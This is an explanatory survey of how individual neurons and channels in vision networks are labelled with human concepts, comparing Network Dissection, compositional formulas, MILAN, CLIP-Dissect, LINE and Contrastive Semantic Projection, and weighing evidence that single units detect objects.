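# Visual concepts in individual neurons and channels: how they are labelled and how consistent they are across layers and models

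## What a unit, a concept and a routing path are

A vision network turns an image into an answer, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many small computing elements, called units. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each unit responds to, by adjusting the numbers inside the network until its answers fit a large set of example images. Even so, some units respond mainly to things that people can name. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that detects bicycle wheels in a network trained to classify objects, and one that detects table lamps in a network trained to classify places.

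Units like these suggest that we might interpret a network by finding the concept each unit stands for, then following those concepts from the image to the answer. This depends on concepts staying the same from one place to another. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) reported "consistent and interpretable semantic concepts across nodes on the routing paths". The nodes are units, and a routing path is roughly the set of units that matter for one image. The quoted phrase doesn't specify what stays the same, or between which things.

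### How an image passes through a convolutional network

A colour image enters a network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Most research on concepts in units concerns convolutional networks, which process this grid with filters. A filter is a small block of weights. In an example from Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes of a university course, a filter covers 5 by 5 pixels and all three colours, which makes 75 weights plus one added constant, the bias. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight w by the number x beneath it, sums the products and adds the bias b. A further step, usually the function known as ReLU, replaces negative results with zero:

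activation = max(0, w · x + b)

The network then repeats the calculation with the same filter at every position, producing a grid of activations called an activation map. The values are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. One filter's output over all positions is called a channel.

Strictly, each value in the map is the output of one neuron, and all the neurons in a channel share the same weights. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each applied at 55 by 55 positions. That makes 290,400 neurons but only 34,944 weights and biases. Separate weights for every neuron would have brought the total to more than 105 million. Because the neurons in a channel differ only in where they are applied, researchers usually count the whole channel as one unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025)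 uses "unit" more broadly, for any single number that a network computes from its input, including weighted mixtures of neurons. The narrower sense, one neuron or one channel, is what matters in disputes about whether single units are special.

Filters in each layer after the first work on the activation maps of the layer below. Each filter covers a small area but runs through all the channels of that lower layer, so a 3-by-3 filter over 20 channels has 180 weights. This lets one channel combine evidence from many. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a unit in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars by combining wheels in the lower part of the area it covers with car windows in the upper part. Pooling layers, which shrink the maps, usually sit between groups of convolutional layers, and fully connected layers at the end turn the last maps into one score per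 class. VGG-16, which many of the studies use, has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined all 512 units of its last convolutional layer.

How much of the image can affect one value in a map? That area is the value's receptive field, and it grows with depth, the distance of the layer from the input. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single route from input to output. If layer l has a filter of width kₗ and moves it sₗ steps at a time, the width in pixels is

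r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

A 3-by-3 convolution, a 2-by-2 pooling step that moves two pixels at a time and another 3-by-3 convolution give a receptive field 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels wide. A field that size can hold an edge or a patch of colour but rarely a recognisable wheel. By the end of VGG-16 the field is 212 pixels wide, and in the deeper ResNet-152 it is 1,507, wider than a typical input image. Pixels near the centre of the field affect the value more because more routes lead from them to it. Still, a deep channel that is active over a wheel may be responding partly to the road or the car body around it.

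### Neurons in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) describes a setup with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 768 numbers per token. With patches of this size, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The tokens pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a small fully connected network processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input.

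In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used the 768 outputs of the fully connected part of each of 12 blocks as units. Each of these neurons produces one number per patch, and arranging the numbers by patch position gives a coarse version of an activation map. This map is meaningful only if each token still corresponds to its own place in the image. According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), tokens keep this spatial information in every layer except the last attention block.

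The larger difference is how much of the image can affect a neuron. Attention spans the full image from the first layer, so early neurons aren't prevented by a small receptive field from responding to whole objects, although Dorszewski and colleagues found mostly colours in early layers. Responses can also depend on the patch grid. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a detector for L-shaped corners, extracted from a transformer's first layer, that responds when a corner fits inside the grid but not when the same corner falls across several patches. The paper also describes transformer neurons as more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks, meaning that one neuron more often responds to several unrelated things.

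### Concepts

In this field, a concept is a property of images that people can name and agree on: a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. For a concept to count as human, Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires only that at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Networks also learn regularities outside this definition, such as a fine texture that is typical of sweaters and predicts them well, but that people do not rely on.

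Several concept names can fit the same object. A wheel is also a round thing, a part of a vehicle and often a dark patch near the ground, so a unit that responds to wheels may be responding to any of these. Whether a test can separate them depends on its images. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, so what a researcher extracts as "basketball" may stand for "orange".

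### Routing paths

A routing path is the set of units, across all layers, that matter most to a network's output for a particular image. Wang and colleagues call a channel critical if setting its output to zero would severely worsen the network's performance. To find these channels, they learn a control gate for every channel and every image, which is a number that multiplies the channel's output. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, define a pathway as a union of paths joining input to output, which makes it a smaller network inside the full one rather than a single chain of units.

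Each routing path is specific to one image, so two photographs of the same car can have different paths. A path records channels but not positions, so if a channel matters only for the lower left corner of the picture, the whole channel is still included. A path identifies units by their importance to the answer but doesn't label them, so a researcher has to find out separately what they respond to.

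This makes a routing path different from a circuit, which Olah and colleagues study. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The weights are the same for every image, so the link from wheels to cars in InceptionV1 exists even when the network processes a photograph of a dog. The routing path for that photograph might not include any part of that link.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

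The phrase from 2018 can refer to four separate claims: one unit responds to one concept across many images, the units on one image's path agree with each other, a concept persists across the layers of a network, or different models each have a unit for the same concept. For each claim, the table uses an imagined channel labelled "wheel" to give a case in which that claim holds while another fails.

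| Consistency | Where it holds | What fails in the same case |
|---|---|---|
| Across images | The channel responds to the wheels of cars, bicycles and prams, and to nothing else. | Across layers: the next layer has a car channel but no wheel channel. |
| Along a path | For a photograph of a car, the path contains the wheel channel, a window channel and a car channel. | Across images: the "wheel" channel also responds to dogs' faces, which this photograph does not contain. |
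| Across layers | Several successive layers each have a wheel channel. | Across models: a second network, trained on the same images, has no wheel channel in any layer. |
| Across models | Two networks each have a wheel channel in a middle layer. | Along a path: for a bicycle in a meadow, each network's path combines the wheel channel with channels for grass and sky. |

Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a car unit in one layer, but the next layer spreads "car" over several units that mainly respond to other things, particularly dogs. A researcher who examined only the first layer would find a car detector and might expect to find it again in later layers. The same network has a unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, which would look like a car detector if tested only on a photograph of a car.

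Agreement along a path is the loosest of the four ideas. Wheel, window and car are different concepts that agree only in the sense that they belong to one object. If agreement required every unit on a path to respond to the same concept, almost no path would qualify, because paths start in layers whose units respond to edges and colours. Persistence across layers is also ambiguous. A later layer may have no wheel channel and still hold enough information, spread over its channels, to tell whether the image contains a wheel. Wang and colleagues compared the paths of different images and did not label individual units, so their results do not settle which of the four claims the phrase expresses.

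### When a part of a model represents a concept

All four claims assume that a unit can stand for a concept, and Freiesleben spells out what that would take. A part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

1. Coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
2. Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction.

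A channel that is active on every wheel in a set of test images meets the condition of coactivation, but so does a channel that is active on every image. To exclude such cases, Oikarinen and colleagues ask that a description of a unit fit the inputs that leave it inactive as well as those that activate it. Their standard, like most published descriptions of units, concerns only the route from the input to the unit. A description can therefore meet it perfectly even if the unit has no effect on the rest of the network.

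Ablation tests a unit's functional role. In their 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues set the output of chosen units to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it still recognised each class of scene. The corresponding test for the wheel channel is whether zeroing it makes the network worse at telling cars from other things, and whether the loss is limited to judgements that involve wheels. A general loss of accuracy would show that the channel matters, but not that its role is specific to wheels.

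Removing a unit can give a misleading result when other units in the network detect the same thing. *Feature Visualization*, a study that generates images to show what excites a network's units, lists "many wheel detectors" within a single layer. If one is removed, the others may compensate, so that accuracy barely changes. Each detector then fails the second condition on its own, though the group might pass it. Freiesleben's definition allows for this, because a "part" of a model can be a single unit or a combination of many.

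Labelled units and routing paths do not by themselves form a single account. A label describes what activates a unit, but may not describe the unit's effect. A unit on a path matters to the answer for one image, but the path does not show which concept, if any, makes it matter.

Researchers hold three views of which part of a network represents a concept. On the single-unit view, an individual neuron or channel can detect a concept by itself. On the path view, the concept a unit represents depends on the routing path it belongs to for a given image. On the distributed view, a concept is a pattern across many units in a layer, and each unit may be part of several patterns.

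## How units are given concept labels

All three views depend on knowing what a unit responds to. A researcher can look at the images that activate a unit most and write down what they have in common, but this is slow when a single layer can have hundreds of units. Since 2017 several methods have automated it, all by comparing a unit's activity with the presence of a concept. They differ mainly in where the candidate labels come from and how a program decides that a concept is present. They also differ in how much of a unit's activation range they use, though most use only the strongest responses, which are a tiny share of the total.

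### Network Dissection

Network Dissection scores how well a unit's activation map outlines a concept in an image. This requires images in which people have already outlined the concepts, so Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, while texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. Software added one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so a point on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

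Labelling a unit takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between the points of the coarse map.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels are the unit's region.
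5. Compare this region with the region of every concept. The best match becomes the unit's label if its score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union, or IoU: the area that two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. For unit k and concept c,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

where Mₖ(x) is the unit's region in image x and L꜀(x) is the region that people labelled with the concept. An IoU of 1 means that the two regions coincide everywhere, and 0 means that they never touch. The sums run over the whole dataset, except that they skip images with no labels of the concept's category. A score for "wheel", which is a part, uses only images in which someone labelled parts.

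### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose that a unit's region contains 400 pixels, the wheels in the dataset cover 1,000 pixels, and the two regions share 56. Together they cover 400 + 1,000 − 56 = 1,344 pixels, so

IoU = 56 / 1,344 ≈ 0.042

The unit counts as a wheel detector, although only 14% of its region lies on wheels. Freiesleben calls the cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues do not justify it. Even the best units they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3.

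This is partly because the threshold T keeps so few locations that even a perfect detector of a large concept scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all locations and T keeps only 0.5%, a unit active only on that concept covers at most a tenth of it, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.5/5 = 0.1. The same calculation gives the share of a unit's region that must lie on the concept for the unit to pass. The figures below are approximate because they ignore the rule about skipped images.

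| Share of all locations that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's region that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 8% |
| 1.25% | 0.4 | 13% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

The cut-off is therefore easier to pass for small concepts than for large ones, and a concept that fills much more than an eighth of the dataset can never become a label. The wheels in the example belong in the second row: if 400 pixels are 0.5% of all locations, there are 80,000 locations, and the 1,000 wheel pixels are 1.25% of them. A region of 400 pixels placed at random would share about 5 pixels with the wheels. The unit's region shares 56, about eleven times as many, but most of the pixels that activate the unit strongly are not wheels, so passing the 0.04 cut-off is good evidence that a unit is associated with a concept but not that it is selective for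 that concept.

Bau and colleagues report that using other cut-offs changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank. This supports comparisons between networks, but it does not help in judging whether a particular label is right.

The threshold T also affects which label a unit gets. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, shows one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both is "brown". Both sets of labels are accurate, because the units share a weak preference for brown but differ in what activates them most. A threshold of 0.5% captures only what activates them most.

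Errors also arise when the word list lacks a concept. Broden has no entry for the corner of a room, so a unit that detects such corners gets no label, or the label of something that often appears there. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap so little with "chair" that it might fail the cut-off. In AlexNet, Network Dissection gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines". The method returns the closest concept in its list, and the output does not show whether a better one was missing.

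### Formulas built from several concepts

A unit that responds to many kinds of sports field has no good label in a list of single words. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed labels to be logical formulas. OR merges two concept regions, AND keeps only their overlap, and AND NOT removes the second from the first. The rest of the procedure follows Network Dissection, with the unit's region defined by its top 0.5% of activations and the label scored by IoU.

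Mu and Andreas used beam search because their 1,105 concepts can be combined into far too many formulas to test them all. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every other concept, scores the results, and keeps the best ten again, repeating until the formulas reach a set length.

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, the average IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one of these units, Network Dissection's best single-concept label is "bullring", which has an IoU of 0.05 and is misleading if taken literally. The ten-concept formula for the same unit includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

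Part of the increase is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose the short ones, and can also add a small concept that happens to overlap stray pixels of the unit's region. A higher score may therefore reflect coincidences in the dataset. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% expressed a meaningful combination, while the rest joined at least some unrelated concepts. Even a meaningful formula may not name what its parts have in common. One unit was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas interpret it as a detector of vertical rails, which Broden does not label. The reader has to infer the shared concept, which takes the human judgement that automatic labelling was supposed to replace.

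Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it may drop a concept that scores badly alone before trying it in the right combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often this happens. To avoid an exhaustive search, which would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in Mu and Andreas's setting, they looked for formulas that a program can rule out without scoring them. Simple counts give the exact effect of joining two concepts for pixels with one label, and upper and lower limits on the effect for pixels with several. The program can discard a formula and all its extensions without losing the optimum if their highest possible score is below the best score so far.

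La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available when the concepts overlapped. Their algorithm finds the best-scoring formula, but that formula is still only the best fit to one set of images, labels and thresholds. They also define a unit's region by any interval of activations, not just the highest, so they can study what a unit does at medium activation. Most work on these formulas keeps only the top 0.5% of activations.

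### Written descriptions

Both methods need images with outlined concepts, which are expensive to make. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) add that such logical formulas apply mainly to convolutional units. Two methods from 2022 do not need outlines at the time of labelling.

The first, MILAN, writes a phrase. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, represent a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, and mark the regions where its activation is above the 99th percentile. To teach a program to describe such sets, they showed the sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks to people, three for each unit, and asked what the marked regions had in common. The resulting 60,000 descriptions served to train two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would use description d for a set of regions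 E. The other estimates p(d), the probability of that description for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions and chooses the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose people would call a certain set "patterns" with probability 0.02 and "bicycle wheels" with probability 0.01, but they use "patterns" for one unit in a hundred and "bicycle wheels" for one in ten thousand. "Patterns" then scores −2.99 and "bicycle wheels" scores −2.76, so the method chooses the more specific phrase even though people are less likely to use it for this set. The factor of 0.2 keeps the effect small. At full strength, the term penalises common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions no longer read like English.

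MILAN can express relations that a word list cannot, such as grass near animals as opposed to grass in general. It makes the same kinds of errors as an image captioner. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, labelled one unit only "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings of the marked region instead of its contents. For a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. The people who wrote its training descriptions also saw only the top 15 images for each unit, so even a perfect imitation of them would not cover the unit's weaker responses.

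### Image-text similarity

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without using human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image, so CLIP can estimate how well any word fits any picture, without labelled pixels.

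The method has three steps. A program uses CLIP to compare every image in a collection with every word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then runs the same images through the network under study and averages the unit's activation map into one number per image. Finally, it looks for the word whose fit to the images best matches the unit's activations. For word t the score is

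score(t) = Σ log(1 + wᵢ(p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) − log p(t)

where p(t | xᵢ) is the probability that CLIP gives the word for image xᵢ. As in MILAN, the last term counts against words that would suit many other units in the layer. The weight wᵢ falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. An image that fits the word perfectly leaves the sum unchanged. One that does not fit at all lowers it by 6.2 if it is the top image and by 3.5 if it is the hundredth.

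Images ranked below the top hundred, which make up 99.8% of a 50,000-image collection, therefore have no effect on the match. Oikarinen and Weng also tried cosine similarity, a simpler measure that uses every image. They compared the two on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit stands for a known class. Cosine similarity picked the right name out of 1,000 for 16% of the units, and the score above did so for 95%. This supports concentrating on strong responses when a unit has one clear meaning, as units in a final layer are trained to have. Hidden units are not trained this way, and their weaker responses may correspond to other concepts.

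CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes. MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection more than four hours and compositional explanations well over fourteen. CLIP-Dissect can also label a unit with a concept that none of the images show. With a collection that contained no birds, it correctly named 22 of 59 final-layer units for bird species, apparently because CLIP and the classifier gave similar scores for how much an image resembles, for example, a heron.

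Averaging the activation map discards where in the image the unit was active, so a unit that responds to the water around a boat can look the same as one that responds to the boat. Oikarinen and Weng report that the method has difficulty with simple, local patterns for this reason, and it sometimes gives units that respond to these patterns the name of a whole object. The method also shares CLIP's limitations, so they expect it to fail on specialised images such as astronomical photographs.

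### LINE: testing labels on generated images

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) finds labels by trial and error, whereas the methods described so far search a fixed set of images once and return the best match. A language model suggests a label, an image generator produces pictures of it, and the unit's response to those pictures guides the next suggestion. The procedure needs access only to the unit's activations, not to the network's weights.

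It begins with a scoreboard of ten concepts. The program measures the unit's response to 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then takes the five classes with the highest scores and five others at random. The random ones give the language model something to contrast with the leaders. Each round then has four steps:

1. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and a list of its own earlier suggestions, and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
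2. The image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five realistic pictures of the concept with varied lighting and camera angles.
3. The network under study processes the pictures.
4. The average of the unit's five activations becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model receives the top three concepts and proposes one that covers them all. The program tests this new concept in the same way, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label.

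Zaigrajew and colleagues give a full record for one unit of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Its scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model first repeated "parallel bars", which was already on the scoreboard, and then proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third round it combined the clues and proposed "weightlifting", which received the highest score, 1.46. The remaining rounds produced "bar", "iron", "heavy bar" and other variations, which all scored lower, and the closing summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

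The method can find labels outside the ImageNet classes, such as "weightlifting", whereas a search restricted to those classes would have stopped at "pool table". But "weightlifting" does not explain why the unit responded more to pool tables than to dumbbells. Once a concept had scored well, the language model kept producing variations on it and never proposed other games or furniture. A polysemantic unit would therefore be labelled with whichever of its concepts the search happened to follow, although readers can still see from the scoreboard that "pool table" came second.

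Across six combinations of network and training data, with 100 units each, the language model's rounds of refinement produced the winning label for 25% of units on average. The other labels came from the ImageNet classes that started the search. The *CoSy* benchmark measures how well a unit's activation separates generated pictures of its label from ordinary photographs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Refinement raised the average score from 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect.

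That comparison favours LINE because the benchmark and LINE's search score labels in much the same way, by how strongly the unit responds to pictures from the same image generator. With a different generator inside LINE, its score fell to 0.93, still higher than the rival methods' scores. A second test correlated the unit's activations on real photographs with a CLIP-like model's scores for how well the label fitted each one. This test covers the whole activation range, and refinement barely raised the average correlation, from 0.045 to 0.047. The extra rounds find concepts that activate the unit more strongly but do little to explain the rest of its behaviour.

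Other failures come from the tools. If the image generator cannot draw a concept, the concept scores badly whether or not it is right, as probably happened to "weighted axis" in the record above. If the starting classes are unrelated to the unit, the language model has no useful information to work from, and LINE failed in this way on a feature for graduation attire. The image generator also accounts for 88% of the computing time, so labelling a whole network takes a lot of computing. Agents that design their own experiments extend this approach, and *AnyBottle* (2026) allows an agent up to 25 rounds per unit.

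### Contrastive Semantic Projection: adding images that leave the unit inactive

Finding images that activate a unit more strongly does not help if they all share something irrelevant. For example, cats like to sit in cardboard boxes, so nearly all the top images for a unit that detects boxes may contain a cat. Any method that uses only those images is then likely to label the unit "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses similar images that barely activate the unit as evidence against the wrong label. In this example, an image of a cat on a sofa would show that a cat alone is not enough to activate the unit strongly.

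The method takes the 30 images that activate a unit most. It pairs each with the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than its average. It then removes from the first image what it shares with the second. If φ⁺ and φ⁻ are CLIP's lists of numbers for the two images, each scaled to length 1, the result is

v = φ⁺ − γ ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ φ⁻

The term in angle brackets is the similarity of the two images, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. The program adds up the 30 results, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly, and chooses the label whose text is most similar to the total.

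As a simplified example of the subtraction, suppose "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles in CLIP's space. An image of a cat in a carton is 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat, and the paired image is pure cat, so the similarity of the two images is 0.8. Without subtraction, "cat" scores higher than "carton", 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 1, the cat part is removed completely and "carton" scores higher, 0.6 to 0. With γ = 0.5, half of the cat part remains and "carton" still scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4.

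The paired images can also help produce candidate labels. For each of 200 features of a CLIP model, Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model a grid of nine activating images and a grid of their partners, and asked for three concepts present in the first grid but absent from the second. On average, 529 of the 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when the model received only the activating images. The greater variety suggests that the labels are more specific, but does not prove that they are more accurate.

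The labels were compared by generating pictures of each one and measuring the unit's average response to them as a share of its maximum on real images. For channels of a ResNet-50, with class names as the only candidates, the share was 34% for Contrastive Semantic Projection, 28% for SemanticLens, which it extends, and 31% for CLIP-Dissect. Adding the labels from paired grids raised the share for Contrastive Semantic Projection to 41%. For these channels, the result improved steadily as γ increased, so the subtraction itself accounted for at least part of the gain. For example, SemanticLens labelled one channel "resort area", while the new method labelled it "thatch palm", a tree that often grows at resorts.

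The same subtraction can remove too much. For one feature that responded to elephants, the paired images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of the animal content, so the best remaining label was "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the method gave "african elephant".

A study of skin lesions had the same problem on a larger scale. The activating and paired images had an average similarity of 0.96, since all of them were close-ups of skin. At that similarity, full subtraction shortens the vector to 28% of its original length, so incidental differences between the photographs can determine the label. When the diagnostic classes were the only candidate labels, the method at full strength did worse than CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens. At γ = 0.5, and with labels from paired grids, it did best. Bouanani and colleagues have no general rule for choosing γ,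 so a user has to try several values. If a dataset has no good near-misses, there is nothing useful to subtract.

Contrastive Semantic Projection is the only one of these methods that deliberately selects images that leave the unit nearly inactive, but it omits those that activate it moderately. Linear Explanations fits labels to all of a unit's activations. In tests on natural images, its labels had a correlation of 0.28 with those activations, compared with 0.24 for Contrastive Semantic Projection.

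### The methods compared

The table sets out what each method requires and the mistake to watch for when reading its labels.

| Method | Form of label | What it needs | Activations it uses | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (2017) | One concept from a fixed list | Images with outlined concepts | Top 0.5% of locations | The nearest listed word in place of the right one |
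| Compositional explanations (2020) | Logical formula | Images with outlined concepts; a long search | Usually the top 0.5% of locations | Long formulas that fit accidents of the dataset |
| MILAN (2022) | Written phrase | Human descriptions of other units, for training | Top 15 images, regions above the 99th percentile | Vague phrases, or descriptions of the surroundings |
| CLIP-Dissect (2022) | Word from any list | CLIP and unlabelled images | Top 100 images, without locations | A whole object in place of a local pattern |
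| LINE (2026) | Short phrase | A language model and an image generator | Responses to generated images, favouring the strongest | One meaning of a unit that has several |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection (2026) | Class name or generated phrase | CLIP, unlabelled images and close near-misses | Top 30 images and 30 below the unit's average | Loss of part of the true concept |

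## The view that single units detect concepts

The single-unit view is older than the automatic labelling methods, and much of its early support came from people who looked at what activated each unit and described what they saw. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 types of scene, such as bedrooms, bookstores and art galleries. The training labels covered only scenes, not objects, so a unit that responded to beds would have acquired that response as a by-product of learning to recognise bedrooms.

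### Object detectors in a scene network

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues first tested whether objects affected how the network classified scenes. They took photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and deleted one object at a time until the network misclassified the scene. At each step they deleted the object whose removal least lowered the correct scene's score, which left roughly the minimum the network needed to classify the scene correctly. For bedrooms, this minimum included the bed in 87% of cases, but the wall in only 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, it included a bookcase in 96%.

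This shows that the network depends on beds, but not that any single unit represents them. To find out what the units responded to, the researchers showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated each unit most. A worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

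The researchers measured how much of an image each unit used in practice by covering small patches at about 5,000 positions and recording where this changed the unit's activation. In the last pooling layer, this area was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the network's design gave a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels. This makes it less likely that a "lamp" unit was responding to the whole room.

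Of the 256 units in that layer, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each of the lamp units preferred a particular type of lamp. The researchers could not say what the other 115 units were for. They suggested that learning might be incomplete, or that these units might form a second description of the scene in terms of textures and parts.

The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which that object was the most useful clue. It correlated less strongly, at 0.54, with how often the object appeared in a large set of scene photographs, so frequency alone may not explain why the network has units for these objects and not others.

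The same five researchers made a more general claim in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). They used networks that average each channel over the image and then multiply the average by one weight per class, so the weights show which channels count towards each class. Units for sofas, tables and fireplaces were important for "living room", and units for dog faces and body fur were important for "Lakeland terrier". They inferred that the network learns a "bag of words" in which each word is a single unit, and that it classifies an image by the combination of words present.

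### How many detectors different networks have

Network Dissection made it possible to compare networks by a fixed rule. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that had at least one detector in a network's last convolutional layer, so fifteen units that detected buildings would count as one concept. ResNet had the most concepts with detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later ranked DenseNet between ResNet and VGG.

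Both papers connect this ranking with depth, but depth cannot fully explain it, because GoogLeNet has 22 layers and ranks below the 16-layer VGG. The last convolutional layer also differs in size, with 2,048 units in ResNet-152, 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. ResNet covers the most concepts, but VGG came first when Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units.

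In 2020, Bau and colleagues examined a VGG-16 scene network with a larger list of concepts and a looser activation threshold. The units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit located airplanes, although the training labels included only places such as "airfield" and "hangar". A simple cut-off on this unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs, which were not in the network's training data, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The unit's IoU with airplanes was only 0.09, so a unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector.

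Training also made a large difference. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. Self-supervised networks learn from tasks built out of the images themselves instead of from human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, putting video frames in order or restoring colour to grey pictures. They had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or on scenes. These were early self-supervised methods, nearly all tested on AlexNet or a variant of it, so the result may not hold for their much stronger successors.

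Networks can develop object units without human labels. In 2020 Bau and colleagues also examined a generative network that had learned to produce pictures of kitchens without any annotations. In one of its middle layers, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects. Units in such a network are active before the picture exists, so a unit that matches ovens helps to draw them rather than detect them.

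In the last comparison, from 2017, Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's final convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. Many more concepts gained detectors, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. They had also removed the fully connected layers, so the extra width may not account for all of the gain. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more. The gaps in Broden's word list could also limit the count.

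### The hypothesis that units represent what the task needs

To explain the pattern, Bau and colleagues propose that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. The network that restored colour took grey images as input and had almost no colour detectors. A network trained to predict the sound accompanying a video frame had some detectors for people and cars, which make characteristic sounds. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found many object detectors in a network trained to write captions, a task that requires naming objects.

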